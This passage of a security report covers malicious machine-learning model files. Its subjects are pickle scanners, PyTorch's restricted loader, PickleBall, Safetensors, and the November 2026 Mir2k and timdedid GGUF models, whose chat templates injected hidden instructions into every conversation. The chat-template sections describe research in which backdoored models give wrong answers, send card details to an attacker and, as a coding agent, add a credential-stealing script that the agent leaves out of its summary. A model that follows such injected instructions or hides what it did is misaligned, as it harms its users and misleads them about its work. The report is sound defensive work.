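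DITTO's 0% false-negative rate is impressive, but it comes from only 92 malicious files. A scanner that missed 3% of malicious files on average would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 92. The researchers built the benchmark and the scanner together, and some of the malicious files were their own examples of weaknesses that DITTO was meant to fix. A test by another team, with attacks designed against DITTO, would be more informative.

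As with ConfigScan, an attacker could hide instructions for the language model in the file. The researchers tried this once, in a file with more than 800 recorded steps, and DITTO still detected the attack. They accept that a more sophisticated message might work. The recorded steps do not depend on the language model's verdict, so a person can check them when that verdict is in doubt.

### A learned classifier and data-flow analysis

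*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) describes a scanner that does not use function names. It calculates what share of a file's instructions each kind of pickle instruction makes up. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, then labels the file as harmless or malicious based on these shares.

The idea is plausible because a normal model contains thousands of instructions for rebuilding arrays, while a small malicious file may contain little besides an import and a call. SafePickle also does not need a new rule each time someone finds another dangerous function.

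The researchers collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. On the files they set aside for testing, their best classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the harmless ones. They report an F1 score of 90.01%, against 62.75% for Fickling, the best existing scanner in that test. An F1 score combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of malicious files caught.

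The gap is probably smaller than these two scores suggest. The detection rates are consistent with a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files. With those counts, SafePickle's 90.01% is the average of its F1 scores for malicious and harmless files, while the existing scanners' scores cover only malicious files. On malicious files alone, SafePickle scores about 82%, which is still well ahead, but that result is based on detecting 14 of only 16 files.

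SafePickle did worse on files from another source. Trained on its developers' own collection and tested on one assembled by Kellas and colleagues, it had an F1 score of 81.22%, below PickleScan's 86.79%. It caught 93% of the malicious files but flagged 39% of the harmless ones, while PickleScan caught 97% and flagged 7%. The classifier had apparently learned some patterns specific to its training collection.

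The comparison with ModelScan is also doubtful. Ohayon and colleagues report that it flagged every harmless file in Kellas and colleagues' collection, but Kellas and colleagues found that it flagged none of those files and missed nine malicious ones. The two teams must have set up the tool or counted its warnings differently. This is hard for others to check because Ohayon and colleagues published their files but not their code.

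SafePickle detected all nine files that the researchers had rebuilt from Liu and colleagues' loading-path examples. It takes less than a thousandth of a second per file, so it could be added to other scanners with little extra delay. The paper leaves for later work how well it would resist an attacker who deliberately made a file's instructions look ordinary.

MalHug, the data-flow tool in *Models Are Codes*, first translates suspicious pickle instructions into Python code. It then marks places where sensitive data can enter the code, such as a read of environment variables, and places where data can do harm, such as a network request. MalHug raises an alarm if data can get from the first kind of place to the second. Its search patterns include the text of common reverse-shell commands.

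MalHug's survey also shows why scanners raise so many false alarms over `getattr`. It found 3,775 uses of the function in pickle models, and an examination of what the models passed to it found no attack.

MalHug detected 91 malicious models, 76 of them in pickle or a related format. The other 15 used Keras's Lambda layers, which can contain Python code. Ten of the models came from `star23`, the account behind one of the reverse shells that JFrog had found. These ten connected to addresses in several countries, including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, so the uploader may have been using other people's servers to hide.

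The researchers did not measure MalHug's false-positive or false-negative rate, because no good collection of labelled malicious models existed in 2024. MalHug also uses parts of Fickling and ModelScan to choose which models to examine, so it probably misses some of the same files they do.

### What false alarms do to a reviewer

Suppose a company scans 10,000 files, 10 of which are malicious, the scanner catches all 10, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert. The table compares PickleScan's false-positive rate on the 706 harmless files with DITTO's on its full benchmark.

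| | At 25.1% false positives | At 0.7% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms from 9,990 harmless files | About 2,500 | About 70 |
| Correct alerts | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | About 1 in 250 | 1 in 8 |
| Time to check every alert | About 210 hours | Less than 7 hours |

DITTO would take about 12 hours of computer time to scan the files, compared with just over half an hour for PickleScan, but using DITTO would save the company about 200 hours of staff time.

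Real malicious files may be even rarer. At MalHug's rate of one malicious model in 7,700, about 1 in 55 alerts would be correct for a scanner with a 0.7% false-positive rate, and about 1 in 1,900 for one with a 25.1% rate. False-positive rates also depend on which models are scanned, as PickleScan's 7% on Kellas and colleagues' collection shows. A company can better estimate its own false-positive rate by running a scanner on a few hundred models it already uses and trusts.

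A reviewer who has checked 200 alerts without finding an attack will probably spend less time on the next one. Liu and colleagues call this the "cry wolf" effect and expect users to stop reading the list of imports altogether. Many alerts will also look alike. A reviewer who has seen dozens of YOLO models use `getattr` harmlessly may be tempted to approve the next `getattr` warning without checking what the function fetches, even though an attacker could use the same function.

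Ignoring everything that PickleScan marks only as suspicious would reduce the number of alerts, but the company could miss attacks. Before version 0.0.31, an attacker could get a dangerous import marked only as suspicious, and in 2026 that rating was the only warning on Hugging Face for two of Pradhan and colleagues' three attacks. It is safer to sort the alerts by function and check what each file passes to that function. A reviewer can then clear a large group of YOLO models quickly and spend the time on the one file that passes something different.

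## The PyTorch weights-only loader, PickleBall and Safetensors: loading weights without running foreign code

A restricted loader can stop most attacks by blocking dangerous instructions in a file, whereas a scanner has to predict what the file would do. PyTorch has such a loader for pickle files, and a research tool called PickleBall adapts the idea to more models. The Safetensors format avoids the problem by leaving instructions out of the file.

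### How the weights-only loader works

PyTorch's weights-only loader reads the same instructions as Python's ordinary unpickler, but it imports nothing, whereas the ordinary unpickler imports any function that a file names. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the weights-only loader allows only the functions and classes needed to load plain arrays of weights and a few basic types. The first allowlist, in PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, covered numbers, text, lists, dictionaries and PyTorch's own types for arrays and parameters.

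If a user loads the 29-byte file that prints "hello" with this loader, it stops with an error at the first instruction, which is to fetch `print`, because `print` is not on the allowlist. The `REDUCE` instruction that would have called `print` comes four instructions later and never runs. Breaking the end of the file, as in the nullifAI models, would not help an attacker, because the loader would already have stopped.

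PyTorch introduced the loader as an opt-in feature in version 1.13, in late 2022. From version 2.4, it warned users that the default would change, according to mikaylagawarecki. The default changed in version 2.6, which PyTorch (2025) announced on 29 January 2025, nine days after ReversingLabs reported the nullifAI models. Kellas and colleagues date the change to November 2024, perhaps because the new default reached PyTorch's nightly test builds before the release.

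### Models that the loader refuses

The default can also prevent honest users from loading models. Kellas and colleagues compared the allowlist with the functions in their 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed something not on the list. Those 219 had 79.6 million downloads in March 2025.

Together they needed only 36 functions and classes from outside the allowlist, many of them from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. A company could review these 36 once and permit the harmless ones, which would be much less work than judging 219 repositories one by one.

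When the loader rejects a file, PyTorch's error message lists two ways to continue, both meant only for users who trust the source. One is to set `weights_only=False`, which lets the file run any code. The other is to add the missing function to the allowlist, which permits much less but is still risky if the function passes its input to something like `eval`.

Without loading a file, PyTorch's `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint()` lists the functions the file needs that the loader does not yet permit. The list can be incomplete because some types, including certain NumPy number types, appear only during loading. A user can then permit a function in one part of a program with `safe_globals`, or use `add_safe_globals` to permit it until the program clears its list of permitted functions.

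Some libraries turn off the weights-only loader without showing the user the setting. The developers of flair, a text-processing library, made its loading function do this because flair's models need functions that PyTorch does not permit. One of these models, `flair/ner-english-fast`, finds names in English text and has had more than a million downloads. Users who follow its instructions load it with flair's function and may believe that PyTorch's new default protects them.

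An administrator can override this by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which makes every call to `torch.load` use the restricted loader, even if a library's code specifies the unrestricted one. The flair model would then fail with an error, and the reviewer would at least learn that it needs special treatment. The variable has no effect on a library that calls Python's pickle module directly.

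### How PickleBall builds an allowlist for each library

PyTorch's list of allowed classes and functions has to suit every model. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues developed, derives a separate list for each library from that library's source code. For example, loading a genuine flair model requires flair's classes but doesn't require system commands. The user has to know which library the model belongs to and trust that library.

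The paper illustrates the method with a small library whose `Model` class contains weights of class `Tensor`. The `__reduce__` method of `Tensor` returns `read_weights_to_tensor`, a function that reads weights from a file.

1. The user names the class they expect to load, `Model`. PickleBall finds no `__reduce__` method in its source code, so it adds `Model` to the list of things that a file may import. It then looks for variants of `Model` and for the types of data that a `Model` contains.
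2. It finds `Tensor`, which does have a `__reduce__` method. PickleBall adds `read_weights_to_tensor` to the import list and also to a second list, of functions that a file may call.
3. The function's only argument is a file name, which is plain text and needs no further function. PickleBall has nothing left to examine, so the policy is complete.
4. When the user loads a model, PickleBall's modified pickle machine checks every import and every call against the two lists.
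5. If the file imports anything else, such as `os.system`, the machine substitutes a placeholder. Any attempt to call or use the placeholder stops the program with a security error.

The placeholders let PickleBall load models that contain leftovers from training, such as paths to output files. Twelve flair models contained classes that the policy had missed, but the models worked because nothing used those classes.

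The policies permit more than the models need, because Python code often does not state what type of data a variable will hold. Flair's policy permits 1,186 imports and 62 calls, while the flair models in the study used 34 imports and six calls. Keeping the list of permitted calls short limits what an attacker could do with the extra imports.

### What PickleBall loaded and blocked

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall and the weights-only loader on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious ones. They counted a harmless model as a success only if it loaded without error and gave the same output on a test input as when loaded with ordinary pickle. PickleBall succeeded with 201 of the harmless models (79.8%) and the weights-only loader with 157 (62.3%). Both blocked all 84 malicious models.

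| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by the weights-only loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

PickleBall's advantage comes entirely from the first four libraries. It did worse on MeloTTS, where two models load a second pickle file while producing speech, and that file needed a function that the policy didn't allow. A user who tried the weights-only loader first, and PickleBall only for models that loader rejected, could have loaded 203 of the 252 models.

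The YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, mostly because of inconsistent names. The YOLOv5 policy permits the class `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, but some model files refer to it as `models.common.Conv`. PickleBall compares full names, so it treats the shorter one as unknown. Ignoring the first part of the name would fix this but weaken the check, since an unrelated package could also contain a `models.common.Conv`.

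PickleBall added 2.62% to the loading time on average, with a median delay of 0.42 milliseconds, compared with a version of pickle written in Python. Python normally uses a faster version written in C, so users could see a larger slowdown. Generating a policy took 9 to 30 seconds per library, and a developer has to repeat it only when the library changes.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, but they were a limited test. Two scanners had already found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to evade scanners. The attacks used functions such as `eval`, which the policies do not permit. None tried to do harm by combining permitted functions, and Kellas and colleagues leave open whether that is possible. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse it, so an ordinary user could not yet apply the tool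 to every library.

### Flaws in the weights-only loader

An allowlist protects users only if the loader enforces it correctly. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a file run commands even with `weights_only=True`. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to the advisory in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, pointed out that people used this setting because PyTorch's documentation called it safe.

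PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6, the same release that made the loader the default. The flaw therefore exposed users of earlier versions who had enabled the loader as a precaution. The public record of the flaw appeared on 18 April 2025, about 11 weeks after the fix.

A second flaw affected versions in which the loader was already the default. Before version 2.10.0, a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run code, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) attributes this to the loader not properly checking the pickle instructions or the description of the stored arrays. PyTorch (2026) released version 2.14 on 2 September, so an up-to-date installation has both fixes.

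In July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues reported that their attack through a replaced part of Python also gets past the weights-only loader. They proposed a defence, but it is unclear whether PyTorch has adopted it.

PyTorch's documentation warns that the weights-only loader may still allow memory corruption and does not stop files designed to crash a program or exhaust the computer's resources. The project's security policy, in Debian's *SECURITY.md*, recommends running untrusted models in a container or virtual machine.

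### Why a Safetensors file has no place for instructions

A Safetensors file has three parts, which Docs.rs specifies exactly. A file with one array of two numbers can be as small as 75 bytes.

| Bytes | What they hold | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 | The length of the header | 59 |
| Next 59 | The header, as text | `{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}` |
| Last 8 | The numbers | Two numbers of 4 bytes each |

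The header describes an array called `weight`. `F32` means each number takes 32 bits, or 4 bytes, and the shape `[2]` means there are two of them. The offsets place the array in bytes 0 to 8 of the data, counting from the end of the header.

The Safetensors loader reads the header and checks that each array's type and shape match its length. Then it passes the numbers to PyTorch or another library. It never looks up a function by name, so if an attacker named an array `os.system`, it would load as an ordinary array with that name.

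The same simplicity makes the Safetensors loader easier to check. According to Docs.rs, the library has about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format that TensorFlow used.

### What the independent audit found

In March 2023, Hugging Face, Stability AI and the research group EleutherAI had Trail of Bits audit the Safetensors library, which took two consultants a week. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) reported ten findings, none of high severity, in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*. In *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, EleutherAI stresses that the auditors found no critical flaw that let a file run code.

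Most notably, the auditors found that the Safetensors loader accepted extra data at the end of a file. An attacker could append a Keras model to a Safetensors model, and a program that reads Safetensors would then load a different model from the same file than a program that reads Keras. The auditors' report also works as two file types. It opens as a PDF and can be unzipped to extract four such model files. Hugging Face changed the loader to reject extra data.

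Another finding concerned headers that use the same array name twice. Hugging Face's loader rejects them, but other programs may keep the first entry or the last, so a reviewer could test one set of weights while the company's server loads another. Hugging Face addressed this by documenting the rule against duplicate names, but developers of other loaders may not follow it. It is therefore safest to test a model with the same software that will run it.

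Several other findings involved malformed files that could crash the program. By 26 April, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. It let the library keep accepting empty arrays because PyTorch produces them too.

The result is reassuring, but the auditors warned that a review of fixed length cannot find everything, and the library has changed since 2023. Kellas and colleagues mention independent "audits" but cite only this report and the sponsors' announcement of it.

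### Converting a pickle model

Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls Safetensors the default format for sharing models on the company's hub. But PyTorch's `torch.save` still writes pickle, and the Hugging Face and PyTorch teams are working on support for Safetensors inside PyTorch. Until that support arrives, someone often has to convert a model to Safetensors. The conversion script that Trail of Bits audited did this in three steps.

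1. It loaded the pickle file with `torch.load`.
2. It picked out the model's named arrays.
3. It wrote the arrays to a new Safetensors file.

A program hidden in the pickle file would run in step 1. The script did not use the weights-only loader, and the script's documentation told users that the new file was safe but did not warn them that making it could be dangerous. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt. Dahlgren and colleagues counted the finding as resolved, although a user who confirmed could still run an attacker's code.

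The reviewer should therefore convert an untrusted pickle file in a container with no passwords and no network access, using the weights-only loader if it can load the file, then copy out only the Safetensors file and delete the container. With an unrestricted loader, code hidden in the pickle file could still change the weights before step 3, so the Safetensors file would contain no code but might not be a faithful copy of the original weights.

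A shared conversion service is an attractive target because it opens files from many strangers. Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* reports that in 2024 HiddenLayer found such a weakness in Hugging Face's service. An attacker could hijack submitted models and send malicious change requests from the service to any repository on the site. A publisher might well have accepted such a request, since it came from Hugging Face's own service.

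Publishers often leave the old pickle file beside the new Safetensors file. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. Meta's Llama 3.1 came with a pickle copy of its weights. People who adapt a model can also reintroduce pickle files. Some modified versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 had Safetensors weights and a pickle file with the training settings. A company that keeps its own copy of a repository can leave out the pickle files so that no program loads one by mistake.

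### Safety and compatibility

PyTorch's security policy describes Safetensors as the safest choice but also the most restricted in what it supports. Safetensors can store arrays and short pieces of text, but not objects of a library's own Python classes. A Qwen model doesn't need such objects, because Transformers can build it from its settings and weights. A flair model's pickle file, however, also refers to flair's own classes. To convert it, someone would have to save that information in another form and write code to rebuild the model.

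A reviewer can start with the publisher's Safetensors file or, if there isn't one, try the weights-only loader. If the loader rejects the file, the error message includes the names of functions the model needs. A team that depends on a few flair or YOLO models could permit those functions after reading their code, or generate a PickleBall policy. The last resort is to load the file without restrictions in a container. If the model has few users, it may be easier to choose a different one.

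### What a safe weights file leaves open

Even when weights are stored in a safe format, the library that uses them can run malicious code. Unit 42 found libraries that ran a model's metadata as code while setting the model up. A safe weights format cannot prevent this, because the metadata is harmless text until the library runs it. One of the libraries was Nvidia's NeMo, which Nvidia fixed in version 2.3.2. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no real attacks of this kind.

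Safetensors also does not restrict the other files in a repository, so custom model code can still run if the user permits it, or without permission, as with the diffusers flaws that Mascellino reported.

Converting a pickle model to Safetensors copies its weights, so a backdoor in those weights will also be in the Safetensors version.

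## The Mir2k models of November 2026: malware in a GGUF file and its chat template

A GGUF file also stores its weights as plain data but can still carry malware. In November 2026, the owner of the Hugging Face account `Mir2k` published two working GGUF models with a Windows program hidden after the weights. A few days later, the owner changed the models' chat templates so that every answer began with a command to start that program.

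### The layout of a GGUF file

A GGUF file has five parts in a fixed order, according to documentation on Mintlify.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | The letters "GGUF", the format's version, and the number of arrays and settings |
| Settings | Named values that describe the model's design and tokenizer, and usually a chat template |
| Table of arrays | The name, shape, number type and starting position of each array of weights |
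| Padding | Filler that makes the weights start at a multiple of 32 bytes, unless the settings give another number |
| Weights | The numbers themselves |

The table gives the position and size of every array, so it also determines where the model ends. Düzgün, who published the case through a project called Malspark, notes that no program for running GGUF models warns about extra data after that point.

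### What a chat template does before each reply

The chat template is in the settings, under the name `tokenizer.chat_template`. Publishers write it in Jinja, a small language for filling text into a pattern. This harmless template uses ordinary English where a real one would have special markers:

```jinja
{% for message in messages %}The {{ message.role }} wrote "{{ message.content }}". {% endfor %}The reply is:
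```

If the user types "What is GGUF?", the template produces this text, and the model continues it:

```
The user wrote "What is GGUF?". The reply is:
```

Jinja can also test conditions. Suppose somebody adds this line at the start of the template:

```jinja
{% if "poem" in messages[-1].content %}Answer in rhyme. {% endif %}
```

A user who types "Write a poem about Rome" will get a rhyming poem, because the template puts "Answer in rhyme." before the request. The chat window shows only what the user typed. For a message without the word "poem", the template produces the same text as before, so a reviewer could chat with the model for hours without noticing the change.

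### The two Mir2k models

On 22 November, the owner of a new account, `Mir2k`, created 14 repositories, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Twelve were empty and were named after models that people were expecting, such as `Qwen4-27B`. The other two offered "uncensored" versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Inkling 2 Mini, meaning versions altered to refuse fewer requests.

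The owner uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, but each file already had an 11.47 MB Windows program after the last array. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the owner replaced both templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart.

The new templates added an instruction, written in French, to begin every answer with one line of PowerShell. If a user pasted the line into PowerShell, it found the largest GGUF file in the user's folders, extracted the program from the end of that file and started it. The first replacement had looked in only one fixed download location, which is probably why the owner changed the templates again.

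The program, called ollie, let the attacker control the computer remotely. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) says ollie could read passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, except those protected by a newer kind of Chrome encryption. It also targeted two cryptocurrency wallets, recorded keystrokes, watched the screen and webcam, and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

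A scheduled task restarted ollie every ten minutes. The program also marked itself as essential to Windows, so ending it crashed the computer. KIberblick therefore advises anyone who finds it to disconnect the computer from the network, leave the program alone and change passwords from another device. The folder `%APPDATA%\ollie` and the file `%TEMP%\d.exe` are signs of an infection, but a computer without them may still have been infected.

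### The three timdedid models

The owner of another account, `timdedid`, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November and advertised them to people who work in security. These files had no hidden program, but their template reacted to the words "What is" in the user's latest message, a phrase common enough to appear in almost any long conversation.

The template then added a fake system instruction for agents that could use PowerShell. The instruction was to download a script from a website and run it in a hidden window. This attack needed a model that obeyed the instruction and an agent with permission to run commands but, unlike the Mir2k attack, it did not need the user to copy anything.

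Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it did. ThreatRoundup recommends running local agents in a disposable virtual machine, away from the user's real accounts.

### Downloads and removal

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. `Mir2k`'s Qwen model had 1,488 of them, its Inkling model 458, and the three `timdedid` copies 482 together. The title of Düzgün's report includes "2400+ Victims", but the report explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected computers is unknown.

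The number of affected computers could be far below 2,428. Everyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program but not the instruction that led to it. Later users were at risk only if they used Windows and pasted the command into PowerShell. Even then, the command would probably have failed if they also had a larger GGUF model from somebody else, because it would have searched the wrong file for the program. On the other hand, a company could have copied one download to many computers.

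All five models were still online when Düzgün published the report on 27 November. Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day, when the download count stood at 2,807, according to Faisal. Disabling the models did not remove the files that people had already downloaded.

Ollama's library of models for local use also had a copy of the `timdedid` model. On 29 November, KIberblick found it still online there with 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the copy without downloading it by matching the file hash in Ollama's records to the one in Düzgün's report. A company can search its own computers for the same hashes, which will also find renamed copies.

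### What the scan could and could not see

Düzgün's scan on 26 November covered every public model repository on Hugging Face, including 226,310 with GGUF files totaling 2.56 petabytes. 自由時報's *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026) explains that Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, can check a model on the hub without downloading all of it. The template and the table of arrays are near the start of the file, so a scanner can find them without reading the weights.

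The scan examined 572,184 chat templates as text and looked for data after the last array. It could not detect harmful behaviour trained into the weights. It was also a snapshot of one day. If Düzgün had run it on 25 November, it could have found the two hidden programs, but both Mir2k templates would have looked clean.

The count of five malicious models is also uncertain. *Canary*, an earlier audit of about 185,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face, reports 24 malicious templates and no false positives. It also looked for templates that suppress parts of an answer, so the two projects may have counted different things. Some of the 24 may have disappeared before November, and some may have been researchers' tests.

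### Why the usual checks found nothing

Neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the live files. Pickle scanners couldn't detect the malware because the files contained no pickle instructions. The hidden program should have been easier for antivirus software to find, but Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick. A model with 9 billion parameters usually takes up more than 4 GB, even when heavily compressed.

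The attacker had also prepared for scanners that read large files. In one model, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, the program was compressed and no longer had the byte patterns that antivirus software recognises.

Existing checks of chat templates detect a different attack. In 2024, a researcher found that a template could run Python code through llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models. Its developers fixed this by rendering templates in a restricted engine, which lets them process text but blocks access to the rest of the computer. The test in Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* renders a template in such an engine and reports attempted escapes. The Mir2k and `timdedid` templates would pass because they only add text, as any chat template does.

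The restriction also depends on the software that runs the model. Cyber Security News describes a 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-5760, in SGLang, a program for running models on servers. An SGLang function rendered templates without the restricted engine, so an attacker could use a malicious GGUF file to take over the server. Users of SGLang need a corrected version as well as a clean template.

The timing also helped the attacker. A reviewer who approved a Mir2k model on 25 November after reading its template would have been right about the template, but from the next day that approval gave no protection to anyone who downloaded the model again.

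### Laboratory tests before the attack

The security company Pillar Security had described the method in July 2025. Its *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* showed that an attacker could put hidden instructions in a GGUF template, and that a repository could display a clean template online while the downloaded file had a malicious one. A reviewer therefore has to read the template in the downloaded file.

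Pillar had told Hugging Face about the problem on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its system and planned no immediate changes. LM Studio, a popular program for running local models, replied that users were responsible for reviewing what they downloaded. The Mir2k models appeared 17 months later.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how well such attacks work. They tested 18 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using clean and altered templates, with and without a trigger phrase. In one test, the phrase "please answer precisely" made the template add an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. In another, a different phrase made the template add an instruction to include the attacker's web address.

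They also tried three of the models as agents in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Here the hidden instruction was to carry out the attacker's task.

| Result | Attack inactive | Attack triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Attacker's address visible in the answer | 0% | 90% |
| Address hidden in an HTML comment | 0% | 81% |
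| Address in encoded form | 0% | 67% |
| Attacker's task completed by Mistral-8B | At most 0.8% | 60.9% |
| Attacker's task completed by GPT-OSS-20B | At most 0.8% | 68.9% |
| Attacker's task completed by Qwen3-8B | At most 0.8% | 19.2% |

The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model was asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had wanted for him. It gave the correct answer, the priesthood, when the attack was inactive, but answered medicine when the attack was triggered.

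The researchers repeated the tests with three models in four inference engines (the programs that run a model): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. On average, the results differed by less than 5% from those in llama.cpp. This is as expected, since each engine renders the same template and gives the model the same text, so switching to another engine offers no protection.

The test with the visible address is the closest to the Mir2k attack, since in both the model only had to copy fixed text into its answer. The 90% success rate suggests that most models would have printed the PowerShell line. The `timdedid` attack is harder to judge. It used a smaller relative of Qwen3-8B, the model that completed the attacker's task least often. But Fogel and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B usually failed because it concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room while reasoning, not because it recognised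 an attack.

Larger models were often easier to manipulate. With the trigger, Llama-3.1-70B answered 0.2% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 19.2% for Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers think that models that follow instructions better also follow hidden ones better, but their study does not establish a causal link. The tested models are several generations old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

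Two demonstrations used real agent software. In one, a shopping agent that reached the payment page sent invented card details to the researchers' server in all four trials, then completed the purchase normally. In the other, a developer asked a coding agent to make a web application "production ready". The agent did so but also added a script that stole users' login data, which it did not mention in its summary.

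Common defences against hidden instructions hardly helped, because they check user messages, web pages and emails, while the template adds its text afterwards as part of the system instructions. In a second set of agent tasks, one defence cut the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate task.

The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, whose scanners flagged none of them, and then removed the models. Düzgün found an attacker using the method on the site, combined with a hidden program and a template that the attacker later changed.

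### Comparing the file's length with the end of its last array

A reviewer can find data after the weights without loading the model. The table of arrays gives each array's starting position, counted from the start of the weights, and the array's shape and number type determine its length.

Suppose the weights start at byte 6,000,000, and the last array begins 5,000,000,000 bytes after that and is 20,000,000 bytes long. The model then ends at byte 5,026,000,000. If the file has 5,037,470,000 bytes, then 11,470,000 bytes, about the size of ollie, do not belong to the model. A few bytes of padding at the end can be normal, but several megabytes are a reason to reject the file.

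This check works even if the attacker has compressed or encrypted the program, because the reviewer doesn't have to recognise it. It would have exposed both Mir2k models on the day they were uploaded, but not the `timdedid` models, which had nothing after the weights. It also misses data hidden elsewhere, such as inside the weights. Düzgün cites *EvilModel* (2021), a study that hid malware there by changing the least important digits of the numbers.

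### Comparing the template with the original publisher's

To check a modified Qwen model, the reviewer extracts `tokenizer.chat_template` from the GGUF file and uses a text comparison tool to compare it with the template in Qwen's own repository. Fogel and colleagues needed fewer than ten extra lines for their attack. Those lines are easy to miss when reading a template that can be hundreds of lines long, but the comparison shows them immediately.

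A difference in the template may be harmless, since people who convert models often edit the template to work around a bug or let the model use tools, according to the PyPI page for a template-testing tool. Fogel and colleagues therefore think that flagging every difference across a whole hub would cause too many false alarms. But a reviewer checking a single model can usually read the changed lines in a few minutes.

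A condition that looks for particular words in the user's message is suspicious, especially if the template then adds an instruction. Any web address, command or encoded text is also suspicious. The Mir2k templates had no trigger phrase, so a reviewer who searched only for suspicious conditions could have missed them. The comparison would still have shown the added French instruction and the PowerShell line.

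Not using the downloaded template is even safer. In llama.cpp, the option `--chat-template-file` replaces the template in the GGUF file with one the user supplies. Using Qwen's official template would have protected users from both attacks, however well the attacker had disguised the instructions. The hidden program would still have been in the Mir2k files, but the model would not have printed the command to start it.

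Hugging Face could do part of this work for everyone. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on the site but only 3,130 different chat templates. A small team could read all the templates once and then review new ones as they appeared. The `timdedid` template would have come up for review on 21 November, and the altered Mir2k templates on 26 November.

Two free tools automate some of these checks. gguf-radar looks for suspicious templates and extra data, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. According to its PyPI page, c4nary reads the template, settings and file structure without running anything. KIberblick had not tested gguf-radar and noted that its code had been public only since 27 November, so users should read the code before running it in isolation.

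### Treating every update as a new download

A team that pinned a Mir2k model on 24 November would not have received the malicious template two days later, but it would still have had the hidden program on its computers, because the pinned version already contained it.

When the publisher releases a new version, the team has to check the file's length and template again before changing the pin. This is easy to neglect if the description lists only a template change. Changing the template changes the hash of the whole GGUF file, so the hash alone cannot show whether the weights are still the same. A reviewer can extract and compare the old and new templates, then compare the weight arrays separately.

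### Safetensors and its separate template file

An attacker could not have hidden ollie after the weights in a Safetensors file, because the loader rejects a file unless the declared arrays fill it exactly.

This rule does not protect the chat template, which is in a separate file. An attacker can change that file without touching the Safetensors weights, and the loader will still accept the weights. The `timdedid` attack would also work this way, since it needed only a template. However, a separate text file is easier to review because the repository's history shows which lines changed.

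## ModelTracer and the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face: running untrusted files under observation

Apart from the restricted loaders, the checks so far don't run anything in the repository. A reviewer can also load a suspicious model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no secrets and little or no network access, and record what it does. ModelTracer, a research tool from 2024, did this with thousands of Hugging Face models. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face through a machine that processed untrusted datasets, which shows that such machines need strong isolation.

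### A normal trace and a suspicious one

To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program has to send the operating system a request, known as a system call. On Linux, the free tool strace records these calls in a list called a trace.

Loading a model should need only a few kinds of system call. This simplified example compares an ordinary PyTorch model with one that steals a key.

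| System calls in the trace | Ordinary model | Suspicious model | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `openat` and `read` on `pytorch_model.bin` | Yes | Yes | Read the weights |
| `mmap` | Yes | Yes | Reserve memory for the weights |
| `openat` and `read` on `~/.ssh/id_rsa` | No | Yes | Read a private key for logging in to other computers |
| `execve` on `/bin/sh` | No | Yes | Start a command line |
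| `connect` to an outside address, then `sendto` | No | Yes | Send data out |

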